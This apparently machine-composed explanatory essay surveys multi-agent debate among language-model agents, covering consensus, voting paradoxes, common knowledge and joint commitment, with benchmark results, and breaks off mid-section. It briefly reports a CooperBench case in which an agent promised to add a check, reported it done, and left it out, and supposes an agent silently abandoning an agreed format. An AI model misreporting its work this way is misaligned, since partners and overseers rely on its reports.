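# When language-model agents critique one another's plans: how debate helps coordination and how it produces incompatible plans

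## How agents that criticise one another are meant to agree on a plan

A language-model agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a task, usually with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how such agents communicate, divides an agent into the model with its memory, an interface that turns inputs into prompts, and the actions that follow from the output. Developers often give one job to several agents and let them exchange messages in ordinary language. The survey distinguishes direct cooperation, where agents share information and do their parts of the job, from cooperation through debate, where they first challenge one another's assumptions and reasoning.

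In a debate, agents criticise one another's proposals and revise their own over one or more rounds, until a vote, a consensus or a judge ends it. Researchers designed debate for questions with definite answers. Developers now also use it to make plans, which are sets of interdependent choices about who does what, how and in what order. This change matters because agents can reach a sensible view through debate and still act in ways that do not fit together.

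### A debate, round by round

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that much of the later work starts from. Several agents, all copies of one model, each answer a question alone. A script then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, repeating this for a set number of rounds. The experiments mostly used three agents and two rounds on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones.

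In one worked example, two agents had to work out the number of gems in a treasure chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made a mistake in its algebra and answered 225. The other found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this, the first agent adopted the figure of 140 rubies but miscalculated the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round it accepted 595.

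This procedure involves less critique than the word "debate" suggests. The prompt for school mathematics supplies the other solutions "as additional information" and instructs the agent to answer again, but not to look for mistakes. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) mainly criticises standard debate for showing every agent every answer without assigning any agent to examine a particular colleague's reasoning. It adds a step between exchange and revision in which each agent sends every other agent support, a rebuttal, a refinement or a question. Four agents produce twelve such messages a round, and the recipient may use or ignore any of them. After each agent has made an initial proposal alone, a full round of mutual critique therefore consists of exchange, criticism and revision.

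The debate then needs a way to end. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that agents commonly reach a decision by majority vote, a judge's ruling, or consensus. Almost every system also has a fixed limit on rounds, since agents holding out for unanimity can deadlock. Tillmann counts it as consensus when nobody disagrees, "or even better" when everyone explicitly agrees. That difference hardly matters for an exam answer, but it matters for a plan because an agent that raised no objection may not have registered the proposal at all.

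The judge comes from a second founding paper, by Liang, He and colleagues (2023), *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. Two debaters speak in turn, one for a proposed answer and one against it. After each round, a third model, the judge, decides whether the debate has produced the correct solution, and the debate ends if it has. If the debate reaches the round limit first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

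### Why critique was supposed to correct errors

Du and colleagues compare debate to solving an exam problem in two ways. If the results match, the student can be more confident in them, and if they differ, the student rechecks the assumptions behind each. Copies of a model tend to give different answers when the model is unsure, so disagreement shows which answers need checking. Debate can reach the correct answer even when every model starts out wrong. In a problem about an interrupted download, ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After seeing Bard's answer, ChatGPT reworked the problem and reached the correct 160.

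Liang and colleagues start from the problem that once a model is confident in an answer, it rarely produces a new idea by reflecting on its own work, even if the answer is wrong. They call this "Degeneration-of-Thought" and suggest biases learned in training, resistance to change, and the lack of outside feedback as causes. A second agent told to disagree should help with each of them. In their example, a small circle rolls once around another with three times its radius, and the question is how many revolutions the small circle makes. The intuitive answer is three, and a model reflecting alone kept to it. The opposing debater pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds one more revolution, which makes four.

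Both papers reported better accuracy than their single-agent baselines, though researchers dispute how much of such gains comes from the debate itself. Du and colleagues wrote that convergence is not guaranteed, but in practice their agents almost always converged, sometimes on a wrong answer that they confidently affirmed. The agents were "agreeable", perhaps because of their training, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

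"Debate" is also the name of an older method, a safety proposal that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues published in 2018 to help people check powerful AI systems. As Du and colleagues describe it, AI systems argue and humans assess the debate. The agents in a team debate have no human audience to convince, and they have to act on the resulting plan themselves.

### Why a plan is harder to agree on than an answer

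Suppose two agents are working on one program. Agent A writes the function that exports the user's data to a file, and agent B writes the function that imports it. A proposes JSON, a text format with named fields that can contain further fields. B proposes CSV, a text format with rows of values separated by commas. Either format works if both agents use it. If A's function writes JSON and B's function reads CSV, the program cannot import the files it exports, even if both functions are well written.

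The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a similar situation, using Michael Bratman's example of two people who intend to paint a house together, one planning to paint it all green and the other all purple. Neither colour is a mistake, but the plans conflict. For Bratman, a shared intention requires each person to intend that their subplans mesh, which means that the subplans are "mutually satisfiable and coherent". An accidental match does not count, because people whose plans match by luck are not disposed to restore the match when circumstances change. Bratman (2022) adds in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that plans are normally partial. People settle the main point early and fill in the details later, under pressure to keep them consistent. "Use JSON" is a partial plan in this sense, because most of the decisions that could break the program are still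 open after both agents have accepted it.

Game theorists call the choice between JSON and CSV a coordination game, because agents do well if their choices match and more than one match is possible. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises David Lewis's standard philosophical account, in which a convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves such a problem for a group. This arbitrariness makes debate difficult, because critique works by producing reasons and there is no reason to favour one of two equally good formats.

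Agents have to guess what their partners will do when they have no convention and exchange no messages. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players each choose a number once, without communicating, and many combinations score the maximum of 1. DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned that its partner would probably choose the middle of the range from 2 to 10, so it chose 6. This was a sensible guess, but the pair would have scored 0.02 if the partner had picked 5. The same problem occurs in physical tasks. *Tensor-Coord* (2026) describes robot plans, made separately by language models, that each look reasonable alone but together put two robots in the same cell.

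Exchanging messages often makes it easy for agents to agree on a plan, but it can also lead them to swap positions. In the debate procedure used by Du and colleagues, all agents revise at once, each responding to what the others wrote in the previous round. Suppose A proposes JSON, B proposes CSV, and each convinces the other. After revision, A proposes CSV and B proposes JSON, so they still disagree. If each agent switches with probability q, independently of the other, they agree after one round only when exactly one of them switches. The probability of that is 2q(1−q), which is never more than one half. For agents that are very easily persuaded, with q at 0.9, it is 18%, and their chance of agreeing within five rounds is only about 63%.

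This example is simplified. Real agents can notice that they have swapped plans, and if they speak in turn, as the debaters in Liang and colleagues' work do, B reads A's concession before replying. Still, the example shows why results about answers may not carry over to plans. On a question with one right answer, the better argument should move the mistaken agent more than the correct one, so the mistaken agent tends to be the one that yields. If two plans are equally good, neither agent has more reason to yield than the other.

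Exact ties between plans are probably rare in real projects, which is the best argument for debating them. If the user's records contain nested lists, for example, CSV will handle them badly, and an agent that points this out during the debate saves the team some trouble. Critique can rule out bad plans, but the team needs another way to choose among the good ones, such as a rule that whoever writes the exporter picks the format.

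A vote also settles less when agents are choosing a plan than when they are choosing an answer, because they still have to carry out the plan. Once a majority has chosen an answer such as 595, the work is over and the outvoted agent's opinion has no further effect. But an agent outvoted on using JSON as the data format still has to write the importer, and its disagreement can affect how it does that.

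### Four ways for the export and the import to fail

A and B may agree on a bad plan. For example, they might both choose CSV and implement it competently, only for the nested records to come back with pieces missing. Their halves of the work are compatible, but the plan doesn't achieve the goal. This is a shared error, the planning equivalent of a debate that converges on a wrong answer.

The agents may also reach the round limit still in open disagreement, after which A ships JSON and B ships CSV. This is plan divergence, in which agents act on plans that they cannot all carry out together. Here the log shows the disagreement beforehand. An unanswered question can also lead to divergence, but it is harder to notice. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same code in separate workspaces, let them exchange messages, and then merged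 and tested the results. In one run, an agent asked its partner which approach it preferred and got no reply, and both carried on with assumptions that might not match. These agents could talk but were not told to debate, so the case illustrates a failure of communication in general.

A disagreement is harder to spot when agents agree on wording but interpret it differently. For example, two agents agree on "JSON, with the date of each record", but A writes 03/04 for 3 April and B's code reads it as 4 March. The log shows a consensus, but it is a false consensus because the agents never specified the date format. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) documents a related problem in pairs where one agent plans and the other acts. The two interpret the state of the task differently even when the actor follows the sub-goal it received.

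Agents debating an answer can also agree on it for incompatible reasons without causing harm. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) show three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. The patient still gets atropine. But if two programmers use the same word for a file format and understand the format differently, their program breaks because each writes code based on their own understanding.

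Finally, one agent may break a clear agreement. For example, A might commit to JSON, find a CSV library already in the code, and switch without telling B. This harms B, because a commitment is a choice that an agent has told others it will keep to and that they rely on. Khatua and colleagues found a case in which one agent promised to insert a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but left it out of the code. Its partner had based its own work on the promise and had no way to inspect the code. In Bratman's account, each party's intention persists only as long as the other's does, but this protects B only if B can find out that A has changed course.

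The last two failures can look identical in the finished code. Khatua and colleagues list a symptom in which agents explicitly agree on how their parts connect, but one of them applies the agreement differently. To tell whether that agent misread the agreement or broke it, an investigator would need to know what each agent understood it to mean at the time. Asking each agent separately to write out the agreement before coding starts would show this.

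### What would show that critique caused the divergence

Suppose agents A and B debate for three rounds and then produce parts that do not fit together. The debate may not be the cause, since the agents disagreed before it began and might have kept disagreeing without it.

To test whether critique makes agents' plans more compatible, a study would record each agent's plan privately before the agents exchange any messages, in enough detail to compare formats, field names and date styles. It would score how well the plans fit together, let the agents criticise and revise them, and score the fit again. Control teams would do the same tasks with the same number of chances to revise, but without critique. The effect of critique would be the change in fit among the debating teams minus the change among the controls.

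The control group is needed to avoid mistaking changes that agents would have made anyway for social influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each copy to answer again the questions on which the copies had disagreed. When the copies had no information about one another, 37% of the answers changed. Among the answers that stayed the same in that condition, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent could see what its peers had chosen. The experiment did not directly test whether agents' plans fit together, but agents revising a file format in private presumably also change their choices without any influence from their peers.

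"Without critique" can mean several things, and a careful study would test more than one. Letting agents see one another's proposals without criticising them would show the effect of seeing the proposals alone. Bao and colleagues add two comparisons that hold the number of extra model calls constant. In one, agents receive general notes on the group's answers, and in the other, they receive critiques they wrote of their own work. These comparisons help separate the effect of critique from the effect of extra computation.

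Existing designs each have part of what is needed. Khatua and colleagues test whether the finished parts work together, and they compare teams with and without a message channel, but removing the channel removes every kind of message, not only criticism. Wang and Yang measure agreement in reasoning before and after a round of debate, with a control group that only votes. On one set of medical questions, the similarity between the reasoning of agents that gave the same answer fell from 0.801 to 0.769 after debate, though outright contradictions also became rarer. The drop in contradictions is uncertain because the analysis excludes the roughly 14% of questions on which no majority formed. On a second set of questions, debate made no clear difference to overall alignment. Still, the before-and-after design is the right one and could be applied to plans.

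Such a study would also need teams that start out in agreement, because critique could split them. Agents A and B might both propose JSON, each raise a fair objection to it, and then only one of them change its mind. That is more damaging than leaving an existing disagreement unresolved, which is the worst critique can do if every pair starts with one agent for JSON and one for CSV.

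## What formal models predict about critique and agreement

Five arguments yield predictions that an experiment on debate and plan coherence could test. One is a simple calculation about agents that revise at the same time. The others come from published theory on voting, debate between language models, unreliable messages, and what people commit to when they act together. Much of this theory concerns judges, generals and drivers, so its assumptions may not hold for language-model agents and are worth checking in each case.

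### Agents that revise at the same time

Suppose again that agent A wants JSON, agent B wants CSV, and each independently switches to the other's plan with probability q in each round. They match when exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2q(1−q). If they stop as soon as they match, the chance that they still disagree after three rounds is (1−2q(1−q))³. That is 12.5% when q is 0.5. It rises to about 55% when q is 0.1, because both agents usually keep their own plans, and also when q is 0.9, because both usually switch and end up swapping plans.

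These numbers illustrate a mechanism, not a finding about real agents, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the agents switch independently. If the two agents' switches have correlation ρ, the chance of a match in one round becomes 2q(1−q)(1−ρ). A good argument for JSON should persuade B to switch and A to stay, which makes ρ negative and a match more likely. With two copies of one model, ρ could be negative or positive. If the model tends to choose JSON, the copy holding CSV tends to switch and the other tends to stay. If the model has no tendency towards either format but tends to defer to colleagues, both copies tend to switch at once. With q at 0.5, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 increases the chance of disagreement after three rounds from 12.5% to 42%.

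Rounds fail less often when the agents take turns. If A decides first and B sees the decision, B can keep its format whenever A has yielded. A round then fails only if neither yields, which has probability (1−q)², or 1% for the very persuadable agents with q at 0.9. A rule that specifies which agent yields eliminates these failures, but the agents may settle on the worse format unless they have criticised both beforehand.

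The assumption that agents revise simultaneously fits standard practice. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) make it too in *Debate or Vote*, describing it as widely adopted and leaving turn-taking to future work. The value of q, the rate at which agents yield, is much less certain for plans. In the experiment by Hao, Wu and colleagues, 29.3% of otherwise stable answers switched to a peer's answer, but these were multiple-choice answers rather than plans. If agents yielded on plans at the same rate, a pair that disagreed would have a 41% chance of matching in each round and a 20% chance of still disagreeing after three. Researchers could easily check how often agents swap plans by counting the debates in which each agent ends a round with the plan its partner held at the start.

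A fixed number of rounds, as in the procedure of Du and colleagues, also risks breaking agreements, because the agents keep criticising after their plans match. If each agent then abandons the shared plan with probability 0.1 per round, 18% of agreements break in each extra round.

### Voting on a plan one part at a time

Larger teams often vote, and voting separately on each part of a plan can produce a plan that no agent wanted. For example, three agents might be updating a program that has a writer, which saves files, and a reader, which loads them. They can switch the writer, the reader or both to a new file format. If they switch only one, they need a converter that turns each file into the other format. If they switch both, a converter would give the new reader files in the old format, which it cannot read.

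| | New writer? | New reader? | Converter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each agent's plan works, but the majority's plan breaks the files.

List and Pettit (2002) begin *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a court example of the same pattern. Three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. A majority therefore finds that there was a contract and a majority that there was a breach, but two of the three judges find the defendant not liable.

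List and Pettit proved that majority voting shares this problem with a wider class of procedures for combining individual judgments into collective ones. A procedure belongs to this class if it works for every combination of individually consistent views, does not depend on who holds which view, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the views on that proposition. When a group has to judge two independent claims and their conjunction, no such procedure can guarantee collective judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction.

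The table shows why for three agents. "New writer", "new reader" and "not both new" each have two supporters, so the procedure must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the procedure rejects all three, completeness requires the group to accept that both parts are new, even though it has refused to accept that the writer is new.

A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions. Under List and Pettit's priority strategy, the agents vote on some questions first and derive the rest. If they vote on the writer and the reader, they choose two new parts and drop the converter, which is agent 1's plan. If they vote on the writer and the converter, they have to keep the old reader, which is agent 2's plan. Voting on the reader and the converter gives agent 3's plan. Whoever chooses which questions to vote on therefore chooses the plan. The group can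 also let one member decide or require a supermajority. With k questions, any threshold above (k−1)/k keeps the accepted judgments consistent, but for three agents and three questions this means unanimity, and these agents don't all agree on any of the questions.

Debate could be another way to avoid an inconsistent majority plan if it brings views closer together. List and Pettit show that majority voting among an odd number of voters gives a consistent plan if the voters can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes are on the other. The median voter's whole plan then wins. The three agents in the table can't be arranged this way, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. If agent 1 persuades agent 3 to accept the new writer and drop the converter, the majority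 plan becomes consistent.

In this example, the vote gives an unworkable plan exactly when all three agents want different workable plans. If each agent picks one of the four workable plans at random, this happens 37.5% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of picking the same favourite and a 10% chance of picking each other plan, it happens about 13% of the time. Copies of one model probably resemble the second case. Developers who give agents different models or roles, hoping for better criticism, move the team towards the first.

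The assumption least likely to hold is that agents decide part by part. Many debate systems vote on complete plans, and such a vote can end in a tie but cannot produce a plan that no agent proposed. Teams may still drift into piecemeal decisions, for instance if a judge extracts the points on which most agents agreed, or if the team decides different parts at different times. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and only in September discovers what this implies for the rest of its budget. An agent that reads the assembled plan and asks what the converter is for would catch the mistake, which is also a reason to hold a round of critique after the vote.

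### Why debate may leave average accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues offer a theorem that, in their model, critique does not make agents right more often. They model an agent's belief as a positive weight for each possible answer, α₁ to α_K. These weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from it and then draws an answer using those probabilities, so its overall chance of giving answer k is α_k divided by the sum of the weights. After reading the answers in a round, including its own, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.

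Suppose each of five identical agents reads all five answers, and each begins with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each is right with probability 60%, so on average three of the five answer correctly. Adding 3 and 2 to the weights gives 6 and 4, which is still 60%. If four agents answer correctly, the belief rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%, but these changes cancel out on average. In general, if an agent's weights sum to S, its belief in the right answer is p and it reads n answers, its expected belief after the round is (Sp + np)/(S + n), which equals p. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

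Voting does help in this model. If the five agents answer independently, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. One round of debate before the vote lowers this slightly to 66.7%, even though the average agent is still right 60% of the time, because debate makes the agents' errors more correlated and so less likely to cancel out.

The algebra requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, because they all add the same counts. The condition can fail after one round in a line of three agents, where the middle agent reads both neighbours and the outer agents read only the middle one. Choi and colleagues give an example in which the three beliefs become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, so the middle agent's belief no longer equals the average of its neighbours' beliefs. In their experiments with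 sparser networks, expected accuracy still stayed close to current accuracy.

Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of five fully connected agents over five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less on four of seven tests. They call the trajectories "essentially flat", but accuracy on the other three tests fell from 54.0% to 49.4% in arithmetic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on school mathematics problems, and from 49.4% to 40.5% in formal logic. The last drop is probably too large to be noise on 126 questions. With Llama 3.1-8B, arithmetic accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first and second rounds. The martingale is therefore a reasonable baseline for these small models, but debate sometimes systematically raised or lowered their accuracy.

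The model leaves out critique. Its agents count how many colleagues chose each answer but learn nothing from their reasons, so a proof and a guess have the same effect. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's private assessment of the debate. If this assessment puts more weight on the right answer than the agent's current belief does, expected accuracy rises. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same result from confidence scores, as long as confidence correlates with being right. More varied first answers raise the chance of starting well but don't change what the debate does afterwards. The neutrality theorem therefore leaves open the empirical question of whether agents can tell good criticism from bad more often than not.

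Choi and colleagues tried to bias the debate towards correct answers. When they locked in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%, but this requires knowing the answers. They also tested more realistic rules that pull agents towards the previous round's majority. These rules improved on ordinary debate, but their averages over the seven tests stayed below the 76.9% that the same model reached by voting on its first answers without debate.

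A rival theory by Hu and colleagues looks more favourable to debate. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), the theory has agents infer a hidden concept behind the question, and it gives conditions under which interaction beats a majority vote. One result is that the next round is more accurate when some response is strongly consistent with the right concept than when none is. This is compatible with the martingale, because Choi and colleagues compare the next round with the current one, not pools that have such a response with pools that don't. In the weights model, too, agents believe more strongly in the correct answer when the pool contains it than when it doesn't.

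For plans, the model's implications for agreement matter more. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, two agents give the same answer 52% of the time before the debate. Even after endless rounds, they would do so only about 58% of the time, because they come to share a belief but still draw their answers from it separately. Du and colleagues saw their agents almost always converge, so something other than this kind of counting must explain why real agents agree so readily. A result about average correctness doesn't show whether agents will give the same answer.

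### Knowing that the other agent knows

Even agents that have settled on one plan may hesitate to act on it if they are unsure that their partners have too. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse this with a puzzle about two generals. They win if they attack together, and either one loses if it attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B then does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and so on.

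No number of confirmations is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose a procedure worked with some number of delivered messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive, so the procedure would also work with one fewer message. Repeating the argument removes every message, and B would have to attack without ever having heard of the plan.

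The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds one level. These levels can make a practical difference. Suppose two children have mud on their foreheads and can see each other but not themselves. Each knows that at least one child is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. If their father announces this to both together and then repeatedly asks who can prove they are muddy, both say no the first time and yes the second, because each infers from the other's no that there is a second muddy child. If he had told each child privately, they would have learned nothing. For agents, the same difference exists between posting a message in a channel that everyone reads and sending it to each agent separately.

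Two agents can fail to reach common knowledge even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses describe two processors whose messages arrive either at once or after a short delay ε. Each further level of "I know that you know" takes another ε, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the processors never reach it. A shared clock and a timestamp in the message would fix this, but real systems always have some uncertainty about timing. Halpern and Moses prove that under such uncertainty no new fact can strictly become common knowledge.

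Computers nevertheless coordinate all the time because, as Halpern and Moses point out, only perfectly simultaneous action needs full common knowledge. For many tasks, it is enough for every processor to learn a fact within a few seconds, eventually, or by the end of a given phase. They warn that databases which record a transaction at slightly different times have a "window of vulnerability" in which their records conflict. And if messages can be lost permanently, nothing can guarantee that the second general will attack, even eventually.

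A high probability of success is much easier to get. If A sends three messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, and attacks regardless, B fails to hear of the attack one time in a thousand. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) examines a randomised version of the problem, which does have a solution.

Language-model agents usually need only the weaker forms. Two agents writing an exporter and an importer both need to know the format before they merge their code, but they don't have to act at the same instant. In a debate run by a script, the rounds work like the phases that Halpern and Moses describe, so developers can guarantee that every agent has received the decision by the end of round two. Developers can also put a convention in every agent's instructions and state there that every agent has it. Halpern and Moses mention this option when they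 discuss information that processors have before they join the system.

When a script delivers the messages, the theorem therefore gives little reason to expect plans to diverge. A more realistic worry is that a message arrives but has no effect, because the recipient ignores it or no longer has it in its context. A confirmation that restates the decision would catch much of this, and confirming the confirmation would add little. The theorem also doesn't cover misunderstanding. Two agents can have common knowledge that they agreed on "JSON, with the date of each record" and still put the day and the month in different orders.

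### What agents owe each other after they agree

Once the agents know what they have agreed, they still have to keep to it. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates the problem with two drivers, A and B. A leads the way until B knows the route home. Each intends to do this as long as the other does, and both know it. But if A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Merely suspecting that the plan has ended can also separate them. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

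Levesque and colleagues first define individual commitment. An agent is committed to a goal if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and keeps wanting to until it believes the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing for the original reason. This definition cannot be extended to a team simply by replacing each belief with a mutual belief and requiring both agents to hold the goal until they mutually believe it is over. If one agent privately discovers that the goal is impossible, it has to give the goal up, even though the two agents do not yet mutually believe that the goal is impossible.

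Levesque and colleagues' solution is the "weak goal". An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it privately believes the goal is achieved or impossible and is trying to make this mutually believed. In a joint commitment, both agents start with the goal itself, and each can count on the other to have at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved or impossible. This definition implies a duty to communicate: an agent that learns that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires a new commitment to tell its partner. The partner keeps working and does not quit on suspicion alone. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) develops the account further.

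Suppose A and B have jointly committed to JSON as the file format, and A then finds a convenient CSV library. Under the theory, A may not drop JSON while it is still possible to use, even if A tells B. The two can agree to dissolve the commitment, and Levesque and colleagues allow them to build in conditions for this, such as an expiry date or a disagreement they cannot resolve. A could reply that their real joint goal was a working program and that JSON was only a means to it. Whether A has broken a commitment then depends on how much of the plan the commitment covered.

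A second theory, SharedPlans, deals with this directly. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed it for groups whose plans are still incomplete and whose members know only part of how to carry them out. Members intend to do their own actions, and they also intend that the group's activity succeed, including the parts others perform. So A intends to write the exporter and intends that B's importer work. Silently switching to CSV conflicts with the second intention, even if nobody promised JSON. The theory also requires the group to have ways of deciding how to fill the gaps in its plan, and developers now use debate for this.

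These theories build a joint intention out of individual attitudes, an approach some philosophers reject. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* quotes John Searle's view that collective intentionality is "a biologically primitive phenomenon" that cannot be reduced to anything else. For software agents, the reductive approach is at least more useful, because a developer can look for each component in the agents' messages and behavior.

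Levesque and colleagues also make assumptions that teams of language models may not satisfy. They assume that an agent which judges a goal impossible never changes its mind, and that agents can always eventually reach the correct mutual belief, which sets aside the difficulty that the two generals face. More importantly, they assume that an agent's goals persist. When a language model writes "I will use JSON", it is an open question whether that statement still guides its choices fifty steps later. In the study by Khatua and colleagues, for example, the promised check never went into the code.

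The theory defines joint commitment but does not predict that agents will have one, so such cases do not refute it. In reading notes on *Teamwork* published by MIT OpenCourseWare, one reader complains of "too much of a distance" between the formulas and a real implementation. That is a fair criticism of the definitions, although a system called STEAM later built joint intentions into software agents. An experimenter could test language-model agents without using the logic by letting two agents agree on a plan, privately showing one of them that the plan cannot work, and counting how often it tells the other before doing anything else.

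### Which of these results will last

Improvements in language models will affect the five arguments differently. List and Pettit's theorem and the generals' problem follow from the structure of the procedure, so they hold for agents of any ability. More capable agents can only avoid them, by voting on whole plans in the first case or accepting less than certainty in the second. The arithmetic of swapping and the martingale depend on how agents respond to one another, so they no longer describe an agent that notices a swap or recognises a sound objection. Joint intention theory sets a standard of conduct that agents may come to meet more or less often.

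None of the arguments can establish how often debate leaves a team with incompatible plans. That depends on how readily agents yield, whether they yield at the same time, how varied their first plans are, and whether they report a change of plan. The theories also give team designers conflicting advice. More varied first proposals improve the odds that some agent starts with a right answer, but they also make a part-by-part vote more likely to fail. If agents yield easily, they settle quickly when they take turns but swap plans endlessly when they all revise at once. A designer therefore has to know which procedure the agents will follow before deciding which kind of agents to use.

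## Experiments on questions with one right answer

The theory leaves open whether agents can tell good criticism from bad. Researchers have mostly studied this with exam questions. When a question has one right answer, researchers can count how often an agent gives up a wrong answer or a right one after reading its peers' reasoning.

In early work, Du and colleagues (2023) found that teams of debating agents beat single agents, but a team generates several times as much text as one agent, which could explain some of the advantage. Smit and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, which is sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer. Both findings are now mainly of historical interest, because later studies use newer models and separate the effect of reading peers' answers from the effect of trying again.

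### What agents gain by trying again

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, teamed ten copies of a small open model. Each copy answered alone, revised its answer twice after reading the reasoning of the other nine, and then voted. Copies in a control condition got the same revision instructions but saw only their own previous answers. The questions were school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics (MMLU-Hard). No agent was assigned to criticize the others, so the experiment tests the exchange of reasoning more than criticism. In the table, "agreement" is the average share of agents that gave the team's most common answer.

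| Model and test | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, revising alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
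| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored 33 points higher with debate than with a single answer, but 35 points higher when copies revised alone. Copies that read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems scored higher still, at 63.2%. Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six comparisons, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Ministral's large drop on GSM-Hard may be partly a formatting problem, because agents could write only 350 tokens per turn on that test. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 for MMLU-Hard after pilot runs in which Ministral in particular often broke the required answer format.

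The same pattern appears with a larger model. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. A vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.2% of the time. After one round of revision, the vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether the agents had read their peers' reasoning or only reconsidered their own. The group got 107 questions right only when agents read their peers' reasoning, and another 107 right only when they reconsidered alone.

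The computation used for a debate can instead be used to draw more independent answers and take a vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covers 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3 to 7 points on three of four tests. A vote over nine independent answers did as well as debate on two of these three tests and 2.3 points better on the third. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Agents in a debate must use part of their token budget to read one another, which *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives as a reason for such results. In its 980 comparisons at equal budgets, self-consistency (voting over independent answers) matched or beat debate 93% of the time, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the budget was large.

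*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also describes many wins and losses that cancel out, so debate can affect individual questions even when its average effect is near zero. If researchers knew what caused the losses, they might be able to prevent them while keeping the wins.

### Why agents give up correct answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied every possible group of three agents made from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each of the ten groups debated 100 questions from each of three tests for two rounds, with five repetitions. The agents read one another's solutions and were told to examine them. The study compared the results of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers.

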